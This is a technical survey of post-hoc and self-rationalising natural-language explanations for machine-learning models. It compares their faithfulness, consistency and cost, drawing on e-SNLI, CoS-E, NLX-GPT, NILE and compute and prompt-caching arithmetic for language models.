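# Post-hoc and self-rationalising natural-language explanations: faithfulness, cost and consistency

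## What are post-hoc and self-rationalising explanations?

A natural-language explanation is a sentence or short passage, in ordinary language, that gives the reason for a machine-learning model's answer. There are two main ways to obtain one. In the post-hoc approach, one model answers and a second model then explains that answer. In the self-rationalising approach, a single model produces the answer and the explanation together. Since about 2018, researchers have trained models on large collections of human-written explanations, and chatbots now give similar explanations when users ask the reason for an answer.

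People want explanations largely because a model can be accurate for bad reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes neural networks that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They beat older methods by a wide margin, but in their training data asthmatics died less often, because hospitals had treated them faster and more closely. A model that has learned this misleading pattern will rate asthmatics as low-risk. A doctor would want an explanation that exposes the pattern, and would be worse off with a fluent medical argument that hid it.

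Much of the research on explaining models uses highlights, which mark the input words that mattered most to the answer. Unlike a sentence, highlights cannot express how the marked words relate. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) points out that marking *woman* and *person* leaves open whether the model learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman.

### One pair of sentences, several systems

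Natural language inference is a standard test of language understanding. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) illustrates the competing designs with the premise "A land rover is being driven across a river" and the hypothesis "A vehicle is crossing a river". The correct label is entailment, and the human explanation is "A land rover is a vehicle".

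In the post-hoc design, one model, the *task model*, produces the answer, and a separate model, the *explainer*, writes the explanation. The task model receives the two sentences and returns "entailment". The explainer then receives the same two sentences plus the line "Label: entailment", and writes "A land rover is a vehicle". It works from the input, the label and whatever it learned in its own training, without access to the task model's internal workings. If the task model had wrongly answered "neutral", the explainer would have received "Label: neutral" and would have had to justify that answer.

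A self-rationalising model receives the two sentences once and returns its answer and explanation together in one text. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained such models from T5, a Google language model that turns one text into another. Their models write the answer, then the word "explanation", then the explanation itself. For the land rover pair, the output would be "entailment explanation: A land rover is a vehicle". The separate explainer can produce exactly the same explanation, so a reader cannot tell from the wording which kind of system wrote it.

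A third arrangement, the explain-then-predict pipeline, uses two models. The first writes the explanation "A land rover is a vehicle" from the two sentences, without a label. The second takes the sentences and that explanation and chooses "entailment".

Large language models can do the same task from a prompt. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reproduces explanations from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. In one example, the text described two little white dogs running, and the hypothesis was that two dogs are moving. Qwen assigned 100% probability to entailment and wrote that the text "directly supported" the hypothesis.

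### Who writes the explanation, and when

The word "post-hoc" conflates whether the task model or another model writes the explanation with whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. These distinctions can vary independently, and researchers define the term differently. Camburu uses it for stand-alone tools that explain an already trained and fixed model, a definition based mostly on what produces the explanation. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, count an explanation as post-hoc if it takes an additional operation after the prediction, whichever model performs it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use the term for methods that can be applied after training, and they acknowledge that the field has no standard vocabulary.

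Researchers classify the same system in different ways. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) built CAGE in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. In CAGE, one language model writes an explanation for a multiple-choice question and a second model uses that explanation to pick the answer. Madsen and colleagues classify CAGE as post-hoc, Camburu lists it among "self-explanatory" models, and Wiegreffe and colleagues treat it as a pipeline, which they contrast with self-rationalising models.

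Rajani and colleagues ran the explanation-writing model in two modes, which they called reasoning and rationalisation, and used "post-hoc" only for rationalisation. In reasoning mode, the model's input was the question and the choices followed by the words "commonsense says", and the model continued from there. In rationalisation mode, the input also contained the answer and ended with "because". They held that explanations written in this second mode could not count as reasoning, since the model already had the label when it wrote them.

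A model that writes its explanation before its label may still have settled on the label first. Wiegreffe and colleagues, following earlier critics, argue that a model can hardly explain a label that does not yet exist, so a model that writes the explanation first must already have made an implicit prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) raises a related worry about chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. It warns that a coherent trace may still "rationalise an answer post hoc". Anyone can check the order of the text, but the order in which the model settled things internally is much harder to establish.

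A little notation separates the two distinctions cleanly. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the answer and *e* for the explanation, with *p* for the task model's probabilities and *q* for those of a separate explainer. The post-hoc design draws *y* from p(y | x) and then *e* from q(e | x, y). A self-rationalising model draws both from a single distribution p(y, e | x), and since it writes one word after another, that distribution splits in one of two ways:

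- answer-first: p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)
- explanation-first: p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

The answer-first formula has the same form as the post-hoc one, with *p* in place of *q*. In both cases, a model generates the explanation from the input and a finished answer. In the answer-first case, the same model also produced the answer, and the argument for self-rationalising models depends on the hope that this makes the explanation more truthful.

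| Design | Who writes the explanation | When | What the writer has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | A separate explainer | After the answer | The input and the task model's answer |
| Same-model post-hoc explanation | The task model, in reply to a further request | After the answer | The input and its own answer |
| Self-rationalising, answer-first | The task model, in the same output | After the answer | The input and its own answer |
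| Self-rationalising, explanation-first | The task model, in the same output | Before the answer | The input |
| Explain-then-predict pipeline | A separate model | Before the answer | The input |

Recent papers on language models often call an explanation post-hoc when the same model writes it after answering. Such an explanation differs little from an answer-first one, because in both cases the answer is already in the text the model continues. Neither case involves a second model, so findings about "post-hoc explanations" in this newer sense may not apply to separate explainers. The term "post-hoc" without a qualifier is best kept for text from a separate explainer.

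Some systems don't fit the table well. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) separate whether the explainer receives the answer from how the models are combined, and they test all four combinations. In one, a single T5 model both answers and explains. A word at the start of the input sets the task, and the model doesn't receive the answer when it explains. Neither output depends on the other. Another system writes an explanation for every possible answer ("entailment because", "neutral because" and so on, in effect) before a task model chooses among the answers. Each explanation argues for a given label, even though it is written before the final choice.

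### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reports what determined the model's answer, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, "A land rover is a vehicle" is very plausible because it is true and is the reason a person would give. Whether it is faithful depends on what determined the task model's answer, which we can't tell from the sentence alone.

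A known flaw in the inference data illustrates the danger. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses used *sleeping* and *nobody* mostly in contradictions, and *outdoors* and *animal* mostly in entailments. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model given only the hypothesis gets the label right 67% of the time. Given the land rover premise and the hypothesis "The driver is sleeping", a task model that has learned this shortcut would answer "contradiction" because of the word *sleeping*. A separate explainer that sees both sentences and the label could then write "A person cannot drive and sleep at the same time". The label is right and the explanation is sensible, but it is false as an account of how the task model chose the label.

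Camburu and colleagues tested whether the shortcut would also work for explanations. They trained one model to predict the label from the hypothesis alone and another to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone, then checked the first 100 test examples by hand. The labels were right in 66 cases, but the explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete ones. So a system that ignores the premise has great trouble writing a correct explanation. If only the task model ignores the premise, however, the explainer can still write a correct one, as in the sleeping driver case.

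Using one model to both label and explain does not by itself make the explanations faithful. Wiegreffe and colleagues quote the developers of an early self-rationalising T5 model, who warned that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". A large network can learn labelling and explaining as separate skills that share little internal computation.

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly, so they measure proxies. One proxy is *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict the task model's outputs, here with the help of its explanations. The observer, or *simulator*, may be a person or another model. Simulatability suits faithfulness better than comparison with human text does. If the task model wrongly answers "neutral" for the land rover pair but explains its answer with "A land rover is a vehicle", the explanation matches the human one perfectly,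 yet it would lead an observer to predict a different answer from the one the model gave. Hase and colleagues similarly object that when explanations are scored by their overlap with human ones, an explanation can score well for supporting an answer that the model did not give.

A simulator can also succeed by guessing the output from the input alone, in which case the explanation contributed nothing. Or the explanation may give the answer away, which researchers call *label leakage*. Human explanations usually leak too. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in the inference data, and about 85% of those in a question-answering set, let a trained model recover the answer without the input. They do not consider a leaking explanation bad, but they think a simulator's success with it proves less. An explanation can also help a simulator without leaking the answer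 and still be unfaithful. "A land rover is a vehicle" leads an observer to expect "entailment", whether the task model relied on that fact or only on the word *river* appearing in both sentences.

### Where the human explanations come from

Most of the training data for the earlier systems comes from two datasets. e-SNLI, from Camburu and colleagues, adds explanations to the roughly 570,000 sentence pairs of an existing inference dataset, SNLI. The copy on Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, has 549,367 pairs for training, 9,842 for validation and 9,824 for testing. The explanations were written by 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the two sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then used those words in an explanation. The instructions asked for sentences that make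 sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." Workers often used templates like "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", so the researchers had 11% of the explanations rewritten. In a sample of 1,000, they still found an error rate of nearly 10%, and almost 20% for entailment pairs, where there is often little to add to the premise.

CoS-E, from Rajani and colleagues, is much smaller and covers multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation reads "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Version 1.0 has three choices per question and explanations for 7,610 training and 950 validation questions. Version 1.11 has five choices per question and explanations for 9,741 training and 1,221 validation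 questions. Mechanical Turk workers again wrote the explanations knowing the right answer, with one worker per question. The quality of the explanations is a weakness, especially in the later release. Hase and colleagues chose the older version because about 20% of the newer explanations belonged to a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question.

The way both groups collected their data affects everything that researchers built on it. Rajani and colleagues asked their workers "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", but the "predicted output" was the correct answer, not a model's prediction. The workers were defending a given label, much as a separate explainer does, so their sentences contain no information about how any model reaches its answers. A model trained to imitate them learns to write plausible justifications, and any faithfulness has to come from something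 else, such as the design of the system.

The first criterion for comparing separate explainers with self-rationalising models is therefore faithfulness. The second is cost. A separate explainer is an additional model to train, store and run, but it leaves the task model's answers unchanged, while training one model to both answer and explain can raise or lower its accuracy. The third is consistency, meaning whether a system's explanations agree with its answers and with one another. Camburu gives the example of a model that explains one answer with "There is a dog in the image" and another answer, about the same image, with "There is no dog in the image". Either the explanations are inaccurate about how the model decides or the model decides badly, and the contradiction alone is not enough to tell which.

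## How is each kind of system built and trained?

Systems that learn to explain from people train on the same kind of record: an input *x*, its correct answer *y* and a human explanation *e*. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* expresses their common objective in one formula. Training adjusts the system so that the human answers and explanations in all *n* records become as probable as possible, given their inputs:

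p(y₁, e₁ | x₁) × p(y₂, e₂ | x₂) × … × p(yₙ, eₙ | xₙ)

Each term can be split answer-first or explanation-first, as before:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

For the land rover pair, suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 and, after writing that label, gives the explanation "A land rover is a vehicle" a probability of 0.2. The joint probability is 0.18. If that explanation never accompanies another label, a model that explains first can reach the same 0.18 by giving the explanation a probability of 0.18 and then "entailment" a probability of 1. The two orders give the same joint probability for every distribution, so the equation alone does not describe how any system works. The choice of order matters when engineers build a separate component for each factor or train one model to write in a fixed order.

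Systems with a separate explainer and answer-first self-rationalising models both follow the first factorisation, p(y | x) · p(e | x, y). They differ in whether the explainer shares the task model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training, and its internal states, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If the task model prefers "entailment" to "neutral", a separate explainer that receives only the winning word gets the same word whether the preference was 51% to 49% or 99% to 1%. A self-rationalising model still has the internal states behind those percentages when it explains its answer, so its explanation could reflect the difference.

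### A task model with a separate explainer

The basic recipe has two training runs. In the first, the task model learns to produce answers from inputs, which requires no explanations at all. In the second, the explainer receives an input with its correct answer and learns to predict the human explanation one word at a time. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −Σ log q(eₜ | x, y, e₁ … eₜ₋₁)

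where eₜ is the explanation's word number *t*. In use, the task model's predicted answer takes the place of the correct one, so the explainer will sometimes have to justify a wrong answer after training only on right ones.

Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues built an explainer of this kind for questions about images (*Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, 2020). They started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that accepts only text, and supplied the image through the outputs of vision models. The simplest version puts the names of detected objects, such as "food" and "table", before the question and answer. They computed the loss only on the explanation's words. Their system had no task model, because they assumed the correct answer was given and studied only how to justify it.

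Kayser, Camburu and colleagues added the missing answer-prediction step when they compared several such systems in *e-ViL* (2021). They used BERT, a Google language model, to predict the answer from the question and the object names. GPT-2 then received the question, the object names and BERT's answer. It received nothing else about BERT's prediction and little information about the image. On one question-answering dataset, a GPT-2 explainer with no image input scored 37.8 on a combined measure of similarity to human explanations, compared with 39.1 for the version with object names.

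Kayser and colleagues designed their own system, e-UG, to give the explainer more information about the image. Its task model, UNITER, processes image regions and words together. UNITER produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each image region and each word of the question, and each vector also reflects the surrounding regions and words. e-UG uses UNITER to predict the answer, then places UNITER's vectors before the text of the question and the predicted answer. GPT-2 continues this sequence with an explanation.

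In e-UG, the task model and explainer have separate weights, but internal information passes between them. Later papers describe this arrangement in conflicting ways. *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) calls the task model and explainer in such systems "completely independent" and objects that this cuts the explanation off from the reasoning behind the answer. Yet it also says that the task model passes both its answer and its "multimodal features" to the explainer. *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training* (Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022) also criticises the separation, but states that e-UG's explainer receives the representations that UNITER uses to predict the label.

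These vectors can carry information that the answer cannot. If UNITER answers "yes" to "Is it raining?", its vectors may hold traces of whether the umbrellas or the wet ground mattered more, or of how close it came to answering "no". The explainer might use those traces, or it might use the vectors only as a good description of the picture, which is what Kayser and colleagues wanted them for. The training loss rewards only agreement with a human-written explanation, so it does not require the explainer to use the traces.

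Training ties e-UG's modules together further. Kayser and colleagues trained them jointly on the sum of the task loss and the explanation loss, so the explanation loss also updated UNITER. Learning to explain therefore changes the task model and may change its answers. The BERT system avoids this because its explainer depends on fixed object names and on nothing that BERT can learn to adjust. A developer who needs an explainer for a model already in service would have to build something like the BERT system, or at least freeze the task model. Because e-UG's explainer is only partly separate, comparing e-UG with a self-rationalising model cannot isolate the effect of separation.

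### One model for the answer and the explanation

The simplest joint design treats the answer and the explanation as one piece of text. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) did this with T5 in *WT5?!*. To request an explanation, they put the word "explain" in front of the input. For a film review that complains about the acting, the model is trained to produce "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The architecture and the loss are the same as in ordinary T5 training.

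WT5 can train on records with and without explanations at the same time. For records without explanations, the input omits "explain" and the target is the label alone. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* argues that a joint model can use only records with explanations, because its formula needs both *y* and *e*. This is true of a model trained only on that formula, but WT5's mixed training can also use records that have only labels.

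The loss over the combined text contains both parts of the first factorisation. For an output of words w₁, w₂ and so on, the model minimises

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y)

Each word counts equally in this sum, and explanations are much longer than answers. Suppose the model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 and each of the six words in "A land rover is a vehicle" a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the answer adds about 0.11 to the loss and the explanation about 4.16, roughly forty times as much. Training then mostly pushes the model to imitate the human sentence.

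Sammani and colleagues applied the one-text approach to images with NLX-GPT. It has a visual encoder, which turns the image into vectors, and a smaller version of GPT-2, which writes the answer and explanation. The encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and its weights stay fixed throughout. The language model is first trained on image captions, then trained with the loss above on questions with answers and explanations. Given an image and a question, it writes something like "yes because the ground is wet and people are using umbrellas". Plüster and colleagues later used the same "because" format with a larger model already trained on many vision and language tasks.

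In principle, such a model can draw on everything it used to produce the answer when it writes the explanation, because each new word depends on the internal states computed for the image, the question and the words already written, including the answer. Sammani and colleagues infer that the explanation is "intrinsic" and connected to the reasoning that produced the answer. Their design makes this connection possible, but their loss does not require it. A model could reach a very low loss by learning what people usually write for a given question and answer, regardless of how it reached its own answer.

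NLX-GPT also shows how close the joint design is to the separate one. Sammani and colleagues point out that it can explain another model's answer if someone adds that answer after the question. It then acts as a separate explainer with the same weights. It still generates the explanation from p(e | x, y), but its internal states now come from reading the other model's answer and contain no record of how that model reached it. If a model's explanations look equally good in both uses, their quality is not evidence that they describe the model's own reasoning. Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Uni-NLX*, extended the design to seven datasets with one model and were more cautious about what it produces. They write in a footnote that its "explanations" do not describe the model's underlying decision process and are "supplementary information concerning the predicted outcome".

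Another group of joint models keeps two losses and adds them with chosen weights. Camburu and colleagues introduced one with e-SNLI, under the name PredictAndExplain. A shared network turns the premise and hypothesis into vectors *u* and *v*, and combines them into a longer vector that holds *u*, *v*, their absolute differences and their products. A classifier predicts the label from this combined vector. A second component writes the explanation and receives the same vector at every word. The explanation also starts with the label as a word: the correct label in training, and the classifier's choice in use. The total loss is

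L = α · L(label) + (1 − α) · L(explanation)

Camburu and colleagues added the coefficient α because the explanation loss, a sum over many words, was much larger than the label loss. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation data. In the land rover calculation above, with α at 0.6, the explanation would still contribute about 26 times as much to the total loss as the answer.

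Hase and colleagues used the same weighted sum, with an α of 0.5, for their T5 models that answer and explain in separate runs. The explanation run uses the same weights as the answer run but doesn't receive its internal states. In one version, it receives the chosen answer as text. In the other, it doesn't, so its only information about the prediction is whatever the shared weights recompute from the input. A system can therefore share weights without sharing internal states, or share internal states without sharing weights.

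| System | Explainer receives the answer | Explainer receives internal states behind the answer | Explainer shares the task model's weights | Explanation training can change the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with a GPT-2 explainer | Yes | No | No | No |
| e-UG | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PredictAndExplain | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| T5 run twice, answer supplied | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
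| T5 run twice, answer withheld | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| WT5 and NLX-GPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

e-UG differs from WT5 in only one column, although papers usually place them on opposite sides of the divide.

### Pipelines that explain before they predict

Comparisons of post-hoc and self-rationalising systems often include explain-then-predict pipelines, which follow the second factorisation, p(e | x) · p(y | x, e). One model generates the explanation before a second model predicts the final answer, so the answer can depend on the explanation but the explanation can't depend on the answer. Researchers hope the explanation will be faithful because the second model uses it to predict the answer.

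Camburu and colleagues built the strictest version, ExplainThenPredict. Its second network, trained separately, sees only the explanation, not the premise or hypothesis, and chooses the label from that. This replaces p(y | x, e) with p(y | e), on the assumption that the explanation contains everything the second network needs. In e-SNLI, the explanation's wording usually reveals the label, but not always. For example, "A woman is a person" can explain both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

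The assumption is weaker for everyday questions. In the hamburger example, the second network would have to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" after reading only that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this information loss by training T5 models on human explanations with and without the original input. Adding the input raised accuracy only from 97.67% to 98.72% on e-SNLI. On the newer release of CoS-E, it raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%, which suggests that human explanations in that dataset leave out much of the information in the question.

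CAGE gives its second model the question as well as the explanation. Rajani and colleagues trained GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, to write the explanation. They then gave BERT one text for each answer choice, containing the question, the explanation and that choice, and BERT's scores determined the answer. They trained BERT with GPT's explanations, so its training inputs were similar to those it would receive in use. But because BERT also receives the question, it can ignore the explanation. For example, it could choose "have fun" because the question contains the words "with friends", and the system's output would look the same as if it had used the explanation.

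Withholding the input from the second network prevents it from predicting the label directly from the input, but the explanation's meaning may still play little part. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that ExplainThenPredict resembles a post-hoc system. Its first network must already have made an implicit prediction, and human explanations for different labels have recognisable forms, such as the "Just because" template for neutral pairs. The second network can infer the label from the form without using the stated reason. In that case, the text causes the final answer through its form rather than its stated reason, and the first network has already made the real decision.

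Kumar and Talukdar designed their own system, NILE, to make this testable. They trained three copies of GPT-2, each on human explanations for one label. For the land rover pair, one copy writes an explanation for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral, whichever label is right. Another model, built on Facebook's RoBERTa, scores these explanations together with the premise and hypothesis. They trained this model on the correct labels with an ordinary classification loss. The system predicts the label with the highest score and shows the user the explanation for that label. Each GPT-2 copy writes its explanation without any information about which label the system will predict.

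Kumar and Talukdar tried several ways of presenting the explanations to the scoring model. In one, the model received all three explanations and the sentence pair as a single text. Deleting the explanations lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.2%.

In another version, the scoring model judged each explanation separately. Deleting the explanations reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 33.8%, about chance level for three labels. The design guarantees this drop, because without explanations the three inputs are identical and the model must give every label the same score. The drop therefore doesn't show that the answers depend on what the explanations say. A better test replaced each explanation with a random one written for a different sentence pair with the same label. Accuracy fell only to 88.1%. The model could recognise that an explanation had the form used for entailment, determine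 from the sentence pair alone whether it was an entailment, and ignore the explanation's content.

To remove this shortcut, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the correct explanation had to score higher than mismatched explanations of the same form. Accuracy was then 91.3% with the correct explanations and 35.3% when they were replaced at random. This is much better evidence that the content of the explanations matters, though Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the model could learn other shortcuts. The result also concerns only the choice among finished explanations and doesn't explain how the three GPT-2 copies came to write them.

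In the baseline that NILE is compared with, RoBERTa chooses a label from the sentence pair alone, and the system then displays the explanation written by the GPT-2 copy for that label. When NILE and this baseline choose the same label, they can show the user the same explanation, even though it helped to determine only NILE's answer.

### The same designs by prompting

A large language model can reproduce all of these arrangements through instructions, without training on human explanations for the task. If a user asks for a label and then a reason, the model works answer-first. If the user asks for reasoning before the label, it works explanation-first. Asking for the reason in a separate message after the answer produces a same-model post-hoc explanation. If the user instead gives the sentence pair and the answer to a different model, that model acts as a separate explainer. In a pipeline,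 one model writes its reasoning without a label, and another receives that reasoning before it answers.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares chain-of-thought with post-hoc explanations from language models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the tested model gives an answer and an explanation, and a separate model, the simulator, uses the explanation to predict how the tested model would answer a related question. The simulator has no part in writing the explanation, so the experiment tests a separate explainer only if another model's explanations replace the tested model's own.

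Prompted models can also be trained, and the target can be something other than human-written explanations. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models specifically to give faithful explanations. Faithfulness improved on all three of their classification tasks and in all three styles of explanation. WT5 and NLX-GPT, by contrast, were trained with losses that reward similarity to human-written explanations.

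The information available for an explanation depends on both the model and the conversation. When the same model answers a follow-up question, it processes the earlier messages with the same weights, so it can reuse or recompute its internal states for the original question and answer. A different model has only the text. If a chat service removes the step-by-step reasoning before the follow-up question arrives, even the same model has to explain its answer without the text that led to it.

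Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer. When the request comes with the question, it is part of the input, so the model computes p(y | x, request), which may differ from p(y | x). *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this concern and cites earlier evidence that asking for explanations changes accuracy. It argues that faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. Sammani and colleagues had combined the two because they believed that separating them disconnects the explanation from the reasoning. Asking the same model for an explanation in a follow-up question partly addresses both concerns, since the answer is already fixed when the request arrives and the model that gave it also writes the explanation.

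## What does each approach cost in storage, compute, labelled data and accuracy?

A separate explainer adds a second model to the system, so it should need more memory and time than a single model that both answers and explains. Sammani and colleagues measured the difference in 2022 when they introduced NLX-GPT, which uses a single model. They compared it with three older systems that use one model to answer a question about an image and another to explain the answer. e-UG pairs UNITER with GPT-2, the earlier RVT pairs BERT with GPT-2, and FME pairs a lighter task model with an LSTM, a type of network that predates models like GPT-2.

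| System | Image encoder | Region proposals | Time (ms) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FME | ResNet-101 | Yes | about 910 | 142 |
| RVT | ResNet-101 | Yes | about 925 | 277 |
| e-UG | ResNet-101 | Yes | about 929 | 277 |
| NLX-GPT | ResNet-101 | No | about 93 | 138 |
| NLX-GPT | ViT | No | about 55 | 182 |

### Where the speed-up came from

Sammani and colleagues describe NLX-GPT as 15 times faster than e-UG, the best earlier system. The ratio is about 17 (929 / 55) when NLX-GPT uses a ViT (vision transformer) as its image encoder, and 10 when it uses ResNet-101, as e-UG does. Part of the speed-up therefore comes from changing the encoder.

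Most of the remaining tenfold difference in speed comes from region proposals rather than joint generation. All three slow systems use an object detector to search the image for areas that may contain objects and turn each one into a vector. FME takes about 910 ms, even though it has 142 million parameters, barely more than NLX-GPT's 138 million.

In *ViLT*, Kim, Son and Kim (2021) timed UNITER at about 900 ms without an explainer. One detector step, which discards overlapping candidate regions separately for each of 1,600 object classes, can take more than 500 ms. If UNITER and its detector account for about 900 of e-UG's 929 ms, the GPT-2 explainer adds only about 29 ms. This estimate is rough because the two timings come from different research groups.

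A developer can drop region proposals without merging the two models. Kim and colleagues' ViLT answers questions from simple image patches in about 15 ms. With a 29 ms explainer it would take about 44 ms, slightly less than the faster NLX-GPT. It scored 71.3 on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, compared with 72.7 for UNITER. *An Empirical Study of Training End-to-End Vision-and-Language Transformers* (2021) eliminated this small loss of accuracy with a region-free model that scored 77.6 and took 53 ms. A merged model can also use region features, as in the version of NLX-GPT that Sammani and colleagues trained when they compared image encoders.

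The memory saving depends more on the design, since NLX-GPT has no task model to store. But NLX-GPT also uses a smaller version of GPT-2 than e-UG does, and FME is almost as compact even though it has two models. Sammani and Deligiannis later cut the number of parameters sevenfold by training one model, Uni-NLX, for seven tasks instead of one model per task. That saving came from merging tasks, so a separate explainer that served all seven would save storage in the same way.

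### The same comparison for a language model

At the scale of current language models, a rough calculation is more informative than the 2022 timings. Processing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. This excludes comparing tokens with one another, which takes little compute for short texts. Suppose the task model has 8 billion parameters (8B), the input has 500 tokens, the answer has 5 and the explanation has 100.

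One 8B model that answers and explains in a single output processes 605 tokens:

2 × 8 billion × 605 ≈ 9.7 trillion operations

With a separate explainer, the task model processes 505 tokens, which takes 8.1 trillion operations. The explainer then processes another 605 tokens, because it has to process the input and the answer before generating an explanation. An 8B explainer adds 9.7 trillion operations, for a total of 17.8 trillion. A 1B explainer adds only 1.2 trillion, for a total of 9.3 trillion, slightly less than the joint model uses.

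These totals assume that every answer comes with an explanation, but many applications need one only occasionally, for example when a user questions a decision. If users ask for explanations in 10% of cases, a separate explainer runs only in those cases, and an answer-first model can stop after its five answer tokens in the other 90%. An explanation-first model generates the explanation every time, because the answer comes after it. Its developer could tell it to answer directly, but the answer would then no longer depend on an explanation and might be different.

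| System | Storage at 16 bits per parameter | Operations per answer, always explained (trillions) | Operations per answer, 10% explained (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8B model, answer-first | 16 GB | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| One 8B model, explanation-first | 16 GB | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 8B task model, 8B explainer | 32 GB | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| 8B task model, 1B explainer | 18 GB | 9.3 | 8.2 |

When explanations are generated only occasionally, the extra computation for a large separate explainer falls from 83% to about 10%. The explainer still needs an extra 16 GB of storage, unless the operator loads it only when needed or already runs that model for other purposes.

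The compute a separate explainer needs depends on both its size and the length of the input, because it has to process the whole text again. The joint model only has to generate 100 more tokens to explain its answer. In this example, the separate explainer needs fewer operations to produce the explanation only if it has fewer than about 1.3 billion parameters (8 billion × 100 / 605). For a document of 5,000 tokens, the threshold falls to about 160 million.

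Operation counts are also an imperfect guide to waiting time. A model can read many input tokens in parallel, but it writes its output one token at a time and fetches its weights from memory at each step. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing speed limits the reading stage and memory limits the writing stage. For a single request, an 8B model would fetch about 1,600 GB of weights to write 100 tokens, compared with 200 GB for a 1B model. A small explainer could therefore finish much sooner than the table suggests, although the gap narrows on a busy server that writes for many users at once.

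### Reusing the work of reading

The joint model uses less compute than a setup with a separate 8B explainer because it processes the input only once. If the request for an explanation arrives in a later message and the system has saved nothing from the first, the joint model has to process all 505 tokens again. The total is then 17.8 trillion operations, the same as with a separate 8B explainer.

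Prompt caching avoids this repetition. A language model computes vectors called keys and values for each token, and uses them to process later tokens. A service can store these vectors and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. Another model ordinarily can't use them, because its weights would produce different vectors.

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, as of December 2026, storing input for five minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading it back costs between 0.025 and 0.1 times the ordinary input price, depending on the model. Output costs five times as much as input. On its recent models, OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for at least 30 minutes, and 0.05 or 0.1 times the input price to read it back. The example above is too short to benefit from caching, because the minimum length is 512 tokens on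 Anthropic's newest models and 1,024 on OpenAI's.

For longer inputs, caching saves money only if users ask for explanations in more than about 26% to 28% of cases. Storing an input adds 0.25 of its ordinary price to every answer, and each later explanation then saves between 0.9 and 0.975 of that price. If users ask for explanations in only 10% of cases, a developer who stores every input would lose money, unless the application is a long conversation that needs the cache anyway.

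A small separate explainer can cost even less. Suppose Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has answered a question about a 5,000-token document and is then asked for a 100-token explanation. At listed prices, the explanation costs about 4.4 cents without a cache and 0.5 cents with one. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, could read the document and the answer from scratch and write 100 tokens for about 0.06 cents. However, Haiku would have only the text to work from, so its explanation would be of a different kind.

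### A separate explainer inside the task model

Small adapters can remove much of the remaining difference in resource use. The standard method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to some of them. The adapted model uses *W* + Δ in place of a frozen weight matrix *W*. The correction Δ is the product of two narrow matrices, so it needs little storage. For example, in an 8B model with 32 layers, an adapter that corrects three 4,096 by 4,096 matrices per layer with a rank (the width of the narrow matrices) of 32 would have about 25 million parameters and take up about 50 MB.

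A developer could let the frozen model answer, then switch on an adapter to explain. This nearly eliminates the extra storage but not the extra computation. The adapter changes every token's keys and values, so the adapted model can't reuse the ones the frozen model computed and has to process the whole input again.

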